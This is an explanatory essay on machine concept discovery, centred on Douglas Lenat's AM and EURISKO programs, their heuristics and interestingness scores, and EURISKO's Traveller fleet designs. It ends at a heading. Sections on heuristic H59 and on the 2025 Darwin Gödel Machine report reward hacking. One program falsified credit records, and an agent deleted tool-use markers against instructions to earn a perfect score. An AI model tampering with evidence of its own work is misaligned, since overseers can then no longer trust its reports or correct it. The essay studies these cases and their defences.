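# EURISKO and the search for interesting concepts without a teacher

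## What it means to discover concepts without a teacher

Since the 1970s, researchers have built computer programs to invent new concepts with nobody marking the answers. For such a program, a concept is a definition it can store, test on examples and build on, such as "prime number" or "ship with no armour". The program starts with a small stock of concepts, alters and combines them to make new ones, and then works on those in turn. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two of the best-known examples: AM (1976), which looked for interesting mathematics, and EURISKO (about 1976 to 1983), which could use its rules to rewrite those same rules. Later researchers replaced his hand-written rules with formulas, rewards for curiosity or language models. All of these systems need some way to judge which new concepts are worth more work.

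Lenat had a practical motive as well as a scientific one. Engineers at the time built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's know-how, by interviewing the specialist and writing down rules. Lenat (1983) observed in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that many young and fast-growing fields had no specialists to interview yet, and that a discovery program might be the quickest way to find useful ideas in those fields.

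### More definitions than anyone can use

Making up definitions is the easy part of discovering concepts. Suppose a program starts with 100 concepts. It has 10 operations that turn one concept into another (take its opposite, say, or its extreme cases) and 5 that combine two concepts in a given order (apply one after the other, or restrict one to the other). The single-concept operations give 10 × 100 = 1,000 new definitions, and the paired ones give 5 × 100 × 100 = 50,000, counting a concept paired with itself. After one round, the program has added 51,000 concepts and holds 51,100. The next round adds 10 × 51,100 + 5 × 51,100 × 51,100, or about 13 billion.

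A computer that wrote a million definitions a second would finish that second round in under four hours. The third would take it about 27 million years. Many of the definitions would be duplicates or nonsense, but a program that threw away 99 percent of the second round would still have 130 million left to look at.

Haase (1987) gave the general form of the problem in *Discovery Systems*. After one round, the number of possible definitions is a polynomial in the number of starting concepts, and its degree is the largest number of inputs that any operation takes (two, in the example above). A program could list all of these definitions, but to get any further it has to feed its outputs back in as inputs, and the count then grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With operations on pairs it grows even faster, because each round roughly squares the previous total. Haase concluded that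 every discovery program must explore only selected parts of the space.

The real programs ran into this at quite small sizes. According to Lenat (1976), in *AM*, the program started with 115 concepts and grew to only about 300 before it ran out of time or memory. Each concept had ten or twenty blank fields to fill in, such as examples and generalizations, which made about 4,000 possible tasks at any moment. A task took ten or twenty seconds of processor time, so a run of a few hours could cover only a small fraction of them. Lenat estimated that at a typical moment an observer would consider about six of the available tasks reasonable to do next.

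Mathematicians had noticed the same thing about their own work long before. In a passage reproduced in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré*, Poincaré wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but that most are "absolutely without interest". He described mathematical invention as "discernment, choice" among these combinations.

### What the teacher used to do

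In his 1983 paper, Lenat orders kinds of learning by how much help the learner gets. At one end is rote learning, in which a teacher provides, for example, the multiplication table and a procedure for using it, and the pupil memorizes both. This passes on existing knowledge efficiently but leaves the pupil little able to use it in new ways. Further along, the teacher shows a series of examples and the learner works out the concept behind them, as Patrick Winston's 1970 program did when it learned what an arch is. The teacher still does a great deal here, because the order of the examples matters. Lenat described the program's sensitivity to that order as critical.

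Without a teacher, the learner has to find its own examples, and often has to design an experiment to obtain a few new pieces of data. Learning by discovery is at the far end of the range. The learner forms a theory from the data so far and uses it to decide what to look at next. For example, a learner studying multiplication this way might try tables in other number bases, or look at which multiplications give products of a particular sort, and might find a faster method or a new problem.

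"Without a teacher" means that the program gets no labelled examples, such as being told that 7 is prime and 8 is not. It also gets no set problems, so nobody asks it for a test of primality or mentions primes at all. Nobody marks its answers either.

A program that discovers concepts without a teacher still depends on people to choose its starting concepts and the operations for changing and combining them. It also needs a world in which it can test its ideas, and in most sciences that requires instruments and physical work. Lenat kept mainly to mathematics, games, programming and other subjects that a computer can simulate or work out internally. He acknowledged the limits of this approach, writing that a program that does its physics inside a Newtonian simulator can rediscover Newtonian mechanics, perhaps in a new formulation, but can never get beyond it, because its world contains nothing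 else. Finally, the program needs a standard of interest to pick its six tasks out of 4,000, and that standard has to come from somewhere even though no teacher applies it case by case.

### Generating, checking and judging

Accounts of machine discovery often run together three different jobs: generating candidates, checking whether they are true or valid, and judging whether they matter.

Lenat's programs generated candidates with heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, "if the situation looks like this, try that", that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to. One of the simplest in the 1983 paper applies to any interesting function that takes two inputs of the same kind. The program defines a new function by using the same thing for both inputs, then studies the result. Addition becomes doubling, multiplication becomes squaring, and set intersection, which keeps only the members two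 sets have in common, becomes the intersection of a set with itself.

AM then ran the new function on randomly chosen sets, got the original set back every time, and recorded the conjecture that A ∩ A = A. A run of examples is weak evidence in mathematics, but this conjecture is easy to prove, because an object belongs to both A and A exactly when it belongs to A. The conjecture is therefore a theorem, but almost nothing follows from it. A ∩ A ∩ A = A is also a theorem, as is A ∩ A ∩ A ∩ A = A, and so on without end. A program with a flawless proof checker and no other guidance could produce such theorems forever without making a mistake.

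Mathematicians can also judge that a statement matters without first checking that it is true. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians cared about it for centuries without having a proof.

The evaluator is whatever does the judging. It may be a rule, a formula, a simulator that plays out a battle between two fleets, a trained model, or a person reading the printout. Interestingness is the program's estimate of how much a concept, conjecture or task deserves further work. For example, a program might score squaring at 600 out of 1,000 and the intersection of a set with itself at 50. In AM, small pieces of code computed this score, and Lenat conceded in his glossary that there was some danger in giving "such a humble scheme" a grand name.

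Another rule raised the interestingness of a class when exactly one of its members had some interesting property. For example, 12 can be written as a product in four ways: 1 × 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. Exactly one of these uses only primes. The same is true for every whole number above 1. This is the unique factorization theorem, one of the foundations of arithmetic, and the rule raised the score of factorization because of it. But the rule could not distinguish a deep fact from a shallow one of the same form. Lenat reported that it also raised the score because exactly one of the products contains a 1.

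He made a similar admission about larger results. AM reached both unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture, and he wrote that it had no way to tell in advance that the first would be more important. This seems slightly inconsistent with the transcript in his thesis, where AM prints a forecast that Goldbach's conjecture will be "cute but useless". But AM's printed explanation makes the forecast less impressive. AM had defined primes using divisors, so it predicted that conjectures relating primes to multiplication would be natural and useful, and that those relating primes to addition would not. A criterion that broad would give a low rating to any statement about sums of primes, regardless of its merit.

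Keeping the jobs separate helps when something goes wrong, because a dull output can have different causes. In the same transcript, AM defines the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. It finds eleven examples but no obvious pattern, and prints a notice that it will forget the concept unless it finds a connection soon. Lenat repeated the session with a person telling AM to continue, and AM then found that the odd numbers of this kind are exactly those that exceed a prime by 2. (An odd sum of two primes must include 2, the only even prime, so it can be written in only one way.) The generator had produced the concept and the checks worked well enough, but the evaluator nearly discarded it, and a person did the evaluator's job instead.

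In a working program, generating and judging concepts overlap. The heuristic about equal inputs applies only to a function that is already "interesting", so some judging happens before anything is generated. A well-chosen set of operations also greatly reduces the work of evaluation. In *EURISKO*, Lenat wrote of the "hit rate" of a set of operations, the share of new concepts that turn out to be meaningful and useful. Even if an excellent generator made one in ten of the 51,000 first-round concepts worth having, the program would still need to find those 5,100 and decide which to take up first.

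### Rewards from outside and inside

Most of the later work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This field has its own terms for standards of interest. An extrinsic reward is a score for reaching a goal set from outside the learner. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of goals set by supervisors or employers. An intrinsic reward is one the learner computes for itself, such as for surprise or novelty. In a maze, ten points for reaching the exit would be extrinsic, and a point for entering any room for the first time would be intrinsic. The learner gets the same ten points each time it reaches the exit, but it can earn the point for each room only once. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) includes this difference in the contrast,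 stating that an extrinsic reward does not depend on what the learner has already experienced.

Designers often use both. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the reward at each moment:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. The intrinsic part mainly keeps the learner exploring when the task rarely gives a reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that other designers drop the first term and use only the intrinsic reward.

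AM was closer to this second arrangement, although it did not learn from rewards in the modern sense. It had no target theorem or stopping condition, and Lenat described its sole aim as maximizing the interestingness of what it was doing. He did not consider it a failure that AM never found the real numbers, and he would have accepted a run that never left set theory. AM was therefore an early attempt at what researchers now call an open-ended learner, a system meant to keep producing new and learnable things with no final task. A program that kept inventing new games and learning to play them would be another example. In practice, AM's runs were short. Lenat explained in a footnote to his thesis that "forever" meant about 100,000 cells of memory and a couple of hours of processor time.

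The word "intrinsic" can mislead because it describes where the score is computed, not who decided what should score. *Five Properties* defines intrinsic rewards as part of the agent's learning algorithm, which a person ordinarily writes. Someone who rewards a program for novelty no longer supplies marked answers, but has still decided that novelty is worth having. Lenat acknowledged this about AM. He wrote that it treated a reason for doing something as good if and only if a heuristic rule had identified it as good, and he had supplied the starting rules himself. So when a program appears to find interesting concepts on its own, the first question is who or what supplied the standard of interest.

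## EURISKO, a program whose rules could rewrite its rules

AM could not add to or change the heuristics Lenat had given it. They suited sets, where AM started, and became less useful as its work moved to numbers. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that AM's hit rate fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. By then AM was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added some new heuristics by hand, and the hit rate rose slightly.

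Lenat concluded that a discovery program needs new heuristics when it reaches new subjects, and he wanted the program to find them itself. In 1976 he planned to treat heuristics as one more field to explore, alongside sets and numbers. He called the program EURISKO, Greek for "I discover". In his 1983 paper on the program, Lenat wrote that the plan had seemed straightforward but was much harder than he had realized, and had only just begun to work.

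### Units, slots and rules about rules

EURISKO stored each concept as a unit, a record with named fields, or slots. For example, the unit for set union (the operation that pools the members of two sets) had the number 650 in its Worth slot. Its IsA slot listed the classes that union belongs to, such as operations on sets and operations with two inputs. From those classes, the program could reach more general units, such as the one for all operations, and use the rules attached to them.

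Each kind of slot had its own unit. The unit for IsA listed Examples as its inverse, so when someone entered "weapon" in the IsA slot of an energy gun from a war game, EURISKO added the energy gun to the examples of weapons. Because slots were units, the program could also invent a new kind of slot much as it invented a new kind of number.

Heuristics were units, just as concepts were. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might apply (IfPotentiallyRelevant), and another held a slower, more careful test (IfTrulyRelevant). Other slots held possible actions, such as making a conjecture, defining a concept or printing a message. A rule that altered concepts could therefore alter other rules, and even itself, without special machinery.

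Russell Greiner (1981) pointed out in *Overview of EURISKO* that AM could not examine the functions it used to compute interest or carry out a task, let alone change them. In EURISKO, the same functions that edited ordinary facts could edit essentially everything. However, Greiner added that users were still making almost all of the significant changes. He expected the program to start improving itself "in the near term".

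In a companion paper, Lenat described a rule that produced other rules. If a class of concepts had two slots that could hold the same type of thing, the rule created a heuristic for studying the cases in which both slots hold the same thing. A function, for example, has slots for its first input, its second input and its output. By pairing the two inputs, EURISKO rederived a good heuristic from AM, which was to use the same thing for both. Pairing an input with the output produced a heuristic for finding fixed points, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. For squaring, these are 0 and 1.

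Another rule improved itself. It looked for a concept in which one slot was unusually interesting compared with another, and defined a new concept by moving the contents of the first slot into the second. For example, the non-examples of "number that is a product of two smaller numbers" are more interesting than its examples, so the rule made them the examples of a new concept, the primes. The rule was slow and tended to create a lot of further work, so the slot about having enough time mattered more for it than for most rules. When EURISKO applied the rule to itself, it produced a copy whose quick test also required plenty of spare processor time. The copy was more useful, the original's Worth fell, and EURISKO archived the original.

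Lenat saw no reason to separate rules about rules from other rules, since the same rule could often do both jobs. EURISKO defined the separate class anyway, and kept it because its members usually took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. In hindsight, Lenat thought this was to be expected, because a program can test a new kind of number by looking at a few examples, but to test a new rule for finding kinds of number, it may have to create a dozen kinds and test each one.

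### Topics, tasks and reviews

EURISKO chose its work in three nested loops. In the outer loop it picked a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anywhere from a few minutes of processor time to, rarely, days. Each topic had an agenda, a list of proposed tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. In the middle loop EURISKO took a task from this list, such as finding prime numbers that are also palindromes, like 131. In the inner loop it chose a heuristic that might help with the task and ran it, which was supposed to take about a minute.

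AM had used a single agenda. In EURISKO, Lenat gave each topic its own because research on a subject often slows down and then picks up again after a lucky find. A program that moved on at every slowdown would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. A task could appear on several agendas. Palindromes are both numbers and symmetrical objects, so a task about them went on the agendas for number theory and aesthetics.

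The reasons for a task could stop applying while it waited, so EURISKO checked them again before starting. Suppose the top three tasks are rated 700, 650 and 600. If the first drops to 620 on rechecking, it goes back into the list and the program rechecks the second. If the second is now rated 640, the program starts it without rechecking the rest, because the ratings of waiting tasks almost never rise.

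After each task, EURISKO counted the rules that had succeeded, recorded the time and memory they had used, and assessed whether the user was still likely to be interested in the topic. If the task had failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible.

Lenat represented these loops as units so that EURISKO could improve them as well, but he reported that its changes to its own control code "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Having the loops in readable form did allow EURISKO to explain what it was doing and, by using the normal duration of each step, often detect when it was stuck in an endless loop.

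### The two values of an energy gun

The statement "ships are large" could mean that each ship is big, or that EURISKO's records about ships take up a lot of memory. Lenat kept such meanings apart by putting "My" in front of the names of slots that described the record itself. In the unit for the energy gun, a Creator slot would have named the gun's inventor, while MyCreator named Lenat, who had typed in the unit.

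EURISKO recorded value in the same two forms. Worth was an estimate of how useful energy guns are on a ship, and MyWorth was an estimate of how useful the unit had been to EURISKO. Both ranged from 0 to 1,000 and started at 500 for the energy gun.

Worth fell to 100 because ships that relied on energy guns kept losing simulated battles. After tens of battles, it was clear that a ship could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to energy guns, and almost all ships did from then on. MyWorth fell to 400 because EURISKO had spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, and little had come of it.

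A program that kept only one number would have trouble with a weapon that is useless in battle but instructive to study. The energy gun was slightly instructive. It cannot hit anything at long range, and from this EURISKO derived the rule that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one of the ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns failed mainly because of armour, so EURISKO had attributed their failure to the wrong cause, but Lenat still thought the rule was good.

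A battle simulator largely determined a weapon's Worth, and EURISKO could not win a battle by giving the weapon a higher score. MyWorth came from EURISKO's own records, including how much processor time a unit had wasted, how many interesting analogies it had led to, and how many of its modifications had been fruitful. EURISKO itself judged which analogies were interesting and which modifications were fruitful, so a mistake in its standards would carry over into MyWorth.

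Lenat usually just called a heuristic's score its "Worth", and it depended on the useful results the rule had produced. For example, EURISKO contained some very general methods, such as hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that improve the result. These rarely led to anything useful, so their Worths were fairly low. When several rules seemed equally suitable, EURISKO preferred those with a higher Worth.

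### From sixty lines to three

Lenat first tried to create new heuristics with the method that had worked for mathematical concepts. He applied AM's heuristics to one another, and "time after time, the results were terrible". The new rules were almost always useless, and often worse.

Lenat eventually traced the trouble to the way he had written the rules down. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, each containing a large block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. EURISKO's operations for changing and combining code worked well on pieces of about two lines. AM's early definitions of mathematical concepts had been about that short, and a small change to one often produced another sensible concept, but the same kind of change usually broke a page-long block. Lenat compared large programs to structures with thousands of parts in unstable equilibrium, where a random change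 is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

Lenat solved this by finding code that many heuristics had in common and giving it a slot of its own. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands into it, and shortened them by leaving out whatever was the same in every rule. He repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until the general IF and THEN slots had disappeared. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operations began to produce good heuristics.

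Besides shortening the code, the slots identified what each piece of it was for. The code in the slot for defining new concepts, for instance, was always a series of commands that created units and filled in their first values, taking about ten seconds per unit. Changing one of these commands would probably produce a rule that defined a slightly different concept. In an undivided block of code, the program would have had no way to tell whether it was changing a relevance test, a definition or a printed message. Lenat wrote that with small slots, meaningful changes came "almost all the time, rather than almost never".

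Even then, Lenat notes in a companion paper, a surprising fraction of the "generalized" heuristics were not perceptibly different from the originals. For example, EURISKO could change the slot containing a rule's English description, which had no effect on what the rule did. Lenat found that a heuristic for checking whether a supposed generalization covered any new cases was even more useful for rules than for mathematics.

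EURISKO also needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, because a growing collection of rules would otherwise fill the old slots with long code again. Lenat came to think that a suitable set of slots mattered even more than new heuristics. This substantially qualified his original idea, since EURISKO could improve its rules only after he had spent years working out a form that made them easy to improve.

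### What EURISKO did with a bad rule

For example, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic was to try generalizing any operation with such a record, so EURISKO added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda and later began work on it.

One of the rules it used for this task changed AND to OR between the conditions in H12's quick relevance test. Lenat did not say what the conditions were, but if H12 required a concept to be a function and to have at least ten known examples, the new version would accept any concept that met either condition.

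The new version passed its quick test much more often, as expected. But it passed the careful test no more often than H12 had, so the extra cases were all false alarms. The new quick test wasn't noticeably faster either, so EURISKO deleted the new rule.

EURISKO then created several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Three of these were never to replace AND with OR in the tests of a heuristic, never to generalize the quick relevance test, and never to change the main connecting word in any slot. A single failure could not show which of the three was right. Lenat wrote that EURISKO treated most of the new heuristics as probably wrong or too extreme. It gave each one only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of the results. It eventually made the rule about AND and OR permanent, along with a variant of the rule about the quick test.

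This is a sensible way to learn from an error, because if EURISKO had strictly followed "never generalize the quick test", it would have had no further cases to show whether the rule was too broad. But the method depends on accurate records, and on the rules staying much the same for long enough that the records are useful. *The Nature of Heuristics*, a 1981 report from the project, states that any heuristic is useful only where people or programs can gather data and where conditions do not change too abruptly or too fast. EURISKO's heuristics about heuristics might not meet this condition, because the program kept rewriting the rules they described.

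AND caused trouble elsewhere too. In Lisp, a programmer can use it to join conditions whose order does not matter, or to make sure that one condition holds before the program checks the next, as in "the list has a first item, and that item is even". If EURISKO generalized the example by removing the first condition, the program could fail on an empty list. After several such errors, EURISKO formed a heuristic for distinguishing the two uses and removing conditions only where their order did not matter.

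It made these errors while working on Lisp programming, a domain that included its own code. Lenat had created units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of EURISKO's own functions. Two of the Lisp functions, EQ and EQUAL, test whether things are the same. EQ is faster, but it is stricter and can reject two separate lists with identical contents, which EQUAL accepts. EURISKO compared examples and correctly conjectured that anything passing EQ also passes EQUAL. It then went through its own code replacing one with the other. Lenat reported that replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless, and that replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly caused bugs but occasionally improved the code. The same work led EURISKO to define a class of fast but dangerous Lisp functions, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for programmers. It also led the program to a type of Lisp object that it could overwrite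 in a way that wrecked the environment it was running in. Once EURISKO could do this, Lenat found it hard to prevent.

### Five hundred hours of mathematics

Lenat also gave EURISKO the set theory concepts that AM had started with and 50 heuristics, which he had condensed from AM's 243 with help from the researchers Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon. EURISKO repeated many of AM's results. It spent about half its time defining useful new objects and operations, about a quarter producing "awful concepts", and about a quarter trying to create new heuristics and slots. These last attempts were rare, but each took a long time.

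Lenat later added number theory, giving the program about 200 mathematical concepts in all. EURISKO had found most of the number theory concepts itself, but Lenat had tidied them up. For example, he replaced a correct but slow method of factoring numbers with a fast one. The program then ran for about 500 hours and evaluated another thousand concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

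A rate of one interesting concept in five is higher than AM's final hit rate of less than one in ten, but the comparison is loose because the two programs had different heuristics and Lenat decided what counted as a hit. The human check also covered only the concepts EURISKO had picked, so it can show that few of those were uninteresting, but not how many of the 800 it passed over were good.

EURISKO found far fewer rules than concepts, with eleven heuristics in 500 hours, or about one every 45 hours. One was that if a program will need a function's inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute that inverse. EURISKO based this on a couple of experiences in number theory. Multiplying two numbers was quick, but finding all the ways to factor a number took so long that searching for a better method would have saved time overall. Lenat thought the program would have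 run better with this rule from the start.

Four of the seven new slots were only for heuristics. Three of these held tests for whether a new function always gives the same output, returns its input unchanged, or is the same as the function it came from. EURISKO needed these tests because so many of its new functions were trivial in one of these ways. The fourth slot was for making conjectures, and EURISKO then added two more slots to record how often each rule's conjecture step ran and how often it ended in an error.

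These are useful discoveries, but they are mostly about how to run a discovery program. The rule about inverses, for example, would help with any slow computation. Lenat wrote that, "sadly", EURISKO had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that great mathematicians had already explored these fields so thoroughly that simple generalization and analogy could find little more. He also thought the cause might be the rigid, traditional way he had organized EURISKO's mathematical knowledge. The run doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, EURISKO had not produced the heuristics Lenat built it to find, at least in the field where AM had run out of good rules.

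### Where people's judgement came in

People set EURISKO's starting values. Lenat created the unit for the energy gun on June 4, 1981, by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. The program later revised the values based on its results, but Lenat also supplied the starting heuristics, which determined what counted as a good result.

People also chose the topics. When Lenat wanted EURISKO to work on games, he pointed to Games with a cursor. This gave Games much more weight than any other topic, although a task on another topic could still come first if its rating was high enough.

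EURISKO also modeled its users, with units for individual people and for groups such as mathematicians. It inferred a new user's interests from small clues. For example, someone who wrote *j* for the square root of −1 was probably an engineer and would be comfortable with large equations. These inferences affected which topics EURISKO chose, how it ordered its work, and whether it moved on after a task. If the user liked conjectures, it ran the conjecture-making parts of its rules first. EURISKO's estimate of what was interesting therefore depended partly on what it predicted a particular person would find interesting, though Lenat admitted that the models were still simple.

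People judged EURISKO's results. They confirmed the 200 mathematical concepts, and during the war-game runs Lenat reviewed the output every morning, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. Although no teacher set EURISKO exercises, Lenat supervised it and could change its scores.

### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see what made it so valuable. They monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had done nothing to help find the conjecture.

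The trick worked because a heuristic gained Worth when the discoveries under its name did well. Suppose that ten rules each find one excellent conjecture. Each rule gets credit for one, while H59 gets credit for all ten, so its Worth rises above theirs. EURISKO's preference for rules with a high Worth would help keep H59 in use. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because EURISKO produced many variations on its rules and favoured those with high scores, and adding a name to a list is much easier than discovering something.

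In Johnson's slightly different version, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. The mechanism is essentially the same, but Johnson's article drew on interviews with Lenat, so it does not independently confirm the story. For decades, outsiders could not check such stories against the program because Lenat did not release it. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer who goes by White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive of old Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since got EURISKO running again.

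Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

H59 changed the record of credit for discoveries, so EURISKO calculated the wrong Worth from false data. Protecting only the formula for Worth would not have stopped this. Banning all new entries in the record would not work either, because a heuristic should be listed there when it really does create something. One solution would be for protected code to track which rule is running and enter that rule's name itself.

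Protecting the evaluator in this way stops a program from tampering with it but does not make its standards good. AM's rule about unique properties had rewarded shallow facts as well as deep ones, and a heuristic that generated hundreds of shallow facts could receive a high Worth without touching any protected code.

Lenat also reported that during what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to delete.

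Lenat rightly put this down to luck. If the rule had been hundredth in line, it would have deleted 99 others first, perhaps including the useful ones that EURISKO had drawn from the failure of H12. Protecting the scoring code would not necessarily have helped, because deleting bad heuristics was a normal part of EURISKO's work. H59 had corrupted the evidence about which rules were good, whereas this rule chose what to delete by who had made it, without using that evidence. Limiting how much a new rule could delete, or keeping copies of deleted rules, would have been a better defence.

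### A similar case in 2025

Programs that rewrite themselves have become much more capable since then, and the same kind of cheating has appeared in them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent repeatedly modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the working ones in an archive as starting points for further versions. Over 80 rounds, the system's score on one standard set of tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent.

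In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes pretended to have used a software tool. Their checking program relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually used a tool. One version of the agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the fault remained. Like H59, it had falsified the evidence without changing the scoring formula. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so picking the highest score would have meant choosing the wrong agent.

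Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to what Lenat did. In their own system, the procedure for choosing which agents to develop further was already fixed. They also found that a low-scoring version was not always a poor starting point, since two ancestors of their best agent had scored worse than their own parents. Lenat's distinction between Worth and MyWorth allowed for this, because a concept could do badly at its task and still lead to good ones. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, makes a similar distinction by measuring how productive a whole family of agents is.

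However, Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a fixed evaluator often cannot measure the value of a really new concept, because much of that value lies in questions nobody can ask until the concept exists. Entropy, for example, became important through the theories and technologies it later made possible. Cao and Yang want systems whose standards can change along with their concepts. Lenat built EURISKO for a similar reason, since AM's heuristics had stopped working well when it moved from sets to numbers. But H59 is a reason to be careful about which parts of the evaluator a program may change. The program could be allowed to revise its ideas about what makes a concept interesting but have no access to the record of which rule discovered the concept.

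## EURISKO's successes in war-game fleets and chip design

EURISKO had its best-known successes in a science-fiction war game and in microchip design. In both, good results were much easier to tell from bad ones than they had been in mathematics, because a fleet could be judged by whether it won its battles and a new circuit by whether it was smaller than the old one.

The game was Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The fleets fought in pairs, and the losers dropped out. Tactics mattered little in most battles, because the fleets' designs determined the result.

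A player had to make about 50 decisions for each ship, such as how thick its armour was and how powerful its engines were. If each decision had ten options, there would be 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ones. The rules ran to well over 100 pages and made many combinations illegal, but there were still far too many legal ones to test one by one.

Lenat had never played the game or, as far as he could remember, watched anyone play it. He entered its rules by hand as 146 units, for things such as lasers, fuel and types of damage. Three of the units were heuristics for running simulated battles. They determined when a battle was over, predicted the winner and checked for endless loops. For example, if one side was ahead and its lead kept growing, the program could predict the winner early. If neither side's strength changed for several rounds, it could declare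 a draw.

He also gave EURISKO a reasonable first fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one enormous gun. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of things within fixed limits, and concluded that about 20 giant ships would be best. Most tournament entrants had the same idea.

### From battles to design rules

EURISKO changed the fleet, discarded any version that broke the game's rules, and simulated a battle between the new fleet and another one. This took between 2 and 30 minutes. The program then listed the differences between the winner and the loser and tried to turn them into design rules.

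If the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour, EURISKO would write several candidate rules that could each explain the result, such as "more ships are better" and "more armour is better". It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, such as a few heavily armoured ships and many lightly armoured ones, and simulated battles between them.

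Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth a little, and tried a very different fleet.

At first the changes were random. As rules accumulated, EURISKO used them to choose its changes, and the fleets moved towards more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. It also found a more general rule that the best choice for almost every feature was near, but not at, the most extreme value the game allowed. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most were almost as slow as the rules permitted.

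Some of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Lenat reported that EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, so the ship was still fully crewed.

Lenat accepted that such tricks probably had little to do with real naval design. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped it, since most human players applied ideas from real warfare and built the kinds of fleets the game's designers expected. He suggested that people might know the program had "arrived" when it first failed to win.

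### Ninety-six slow ships

The 1981 tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum post by collins355, reproduces the list of EURISKO's ships. Seventy-five of the 96 were slow, heavily armoured missile ships built inside hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap hulls. The other 21 included tankers, a few ships with large guns, and some very small craft.

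The main ships also carried a few weak weapons that were of little use in a fight. Lenat explained that a ship's single laser was there to absorb damage. One player gave a likely reason in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues. When a hit destroyed a weapon in a given category, the defender could choose which one to lose, so a useless weapon worked as extra armour.

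A typical opponent began with 20 ships against EURISKO's 96. After the first exchange of fire, the opponent had 15 ships left and EURISKO had 81. The counts fell to 11 and 70 after the second exchange, and to 1 and 46 after the fourth. The fifth exchange destroyed the opponent's last ship.

EURISKO lost far more ships than it sank, but it lost a smaller share of its fleet than its opponent did. In the first exchange, EURISKO lost 16 percent of its ships and the opponent lost 25 percent. The opponent therefore had less firepower for the second exchange, and the gap kept widening. In the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, a player who signs himself Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law. In the law's best-known form, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers when all units can fire at one another.

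One of the small craft was there to hold the front line while other ships were repaired. In an early simulation, an otherwise terrible fleet had lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Because a player could withdraw damaged ships behind the front line and repair them, a fleet with one unhittable ship could leave it in front, repair the rest, and start the battle again.

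EURISKO also looked for a ship that could destroy such a lifeboat, in case an opponent had one. It settled on a slow, unarmoured ship with the best aiming computer available and a single huge particle accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its beam did nothing to heavy armour, but the weapon was easy to aim. Almost any normal warship could have destroyed this ship.

Neither type of ship had to fight. EURISKO's second opponent did the calculations and resigned before anyone fired a shot, and later opponents gave up within a round or two. The other finalist had also built a fleet with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, but he had no unhittable ship and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat explained that he could withdraw and repair his own fleet as often as he liked, and the finalist surrendered after doing the calculations.

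### New rules in 1982

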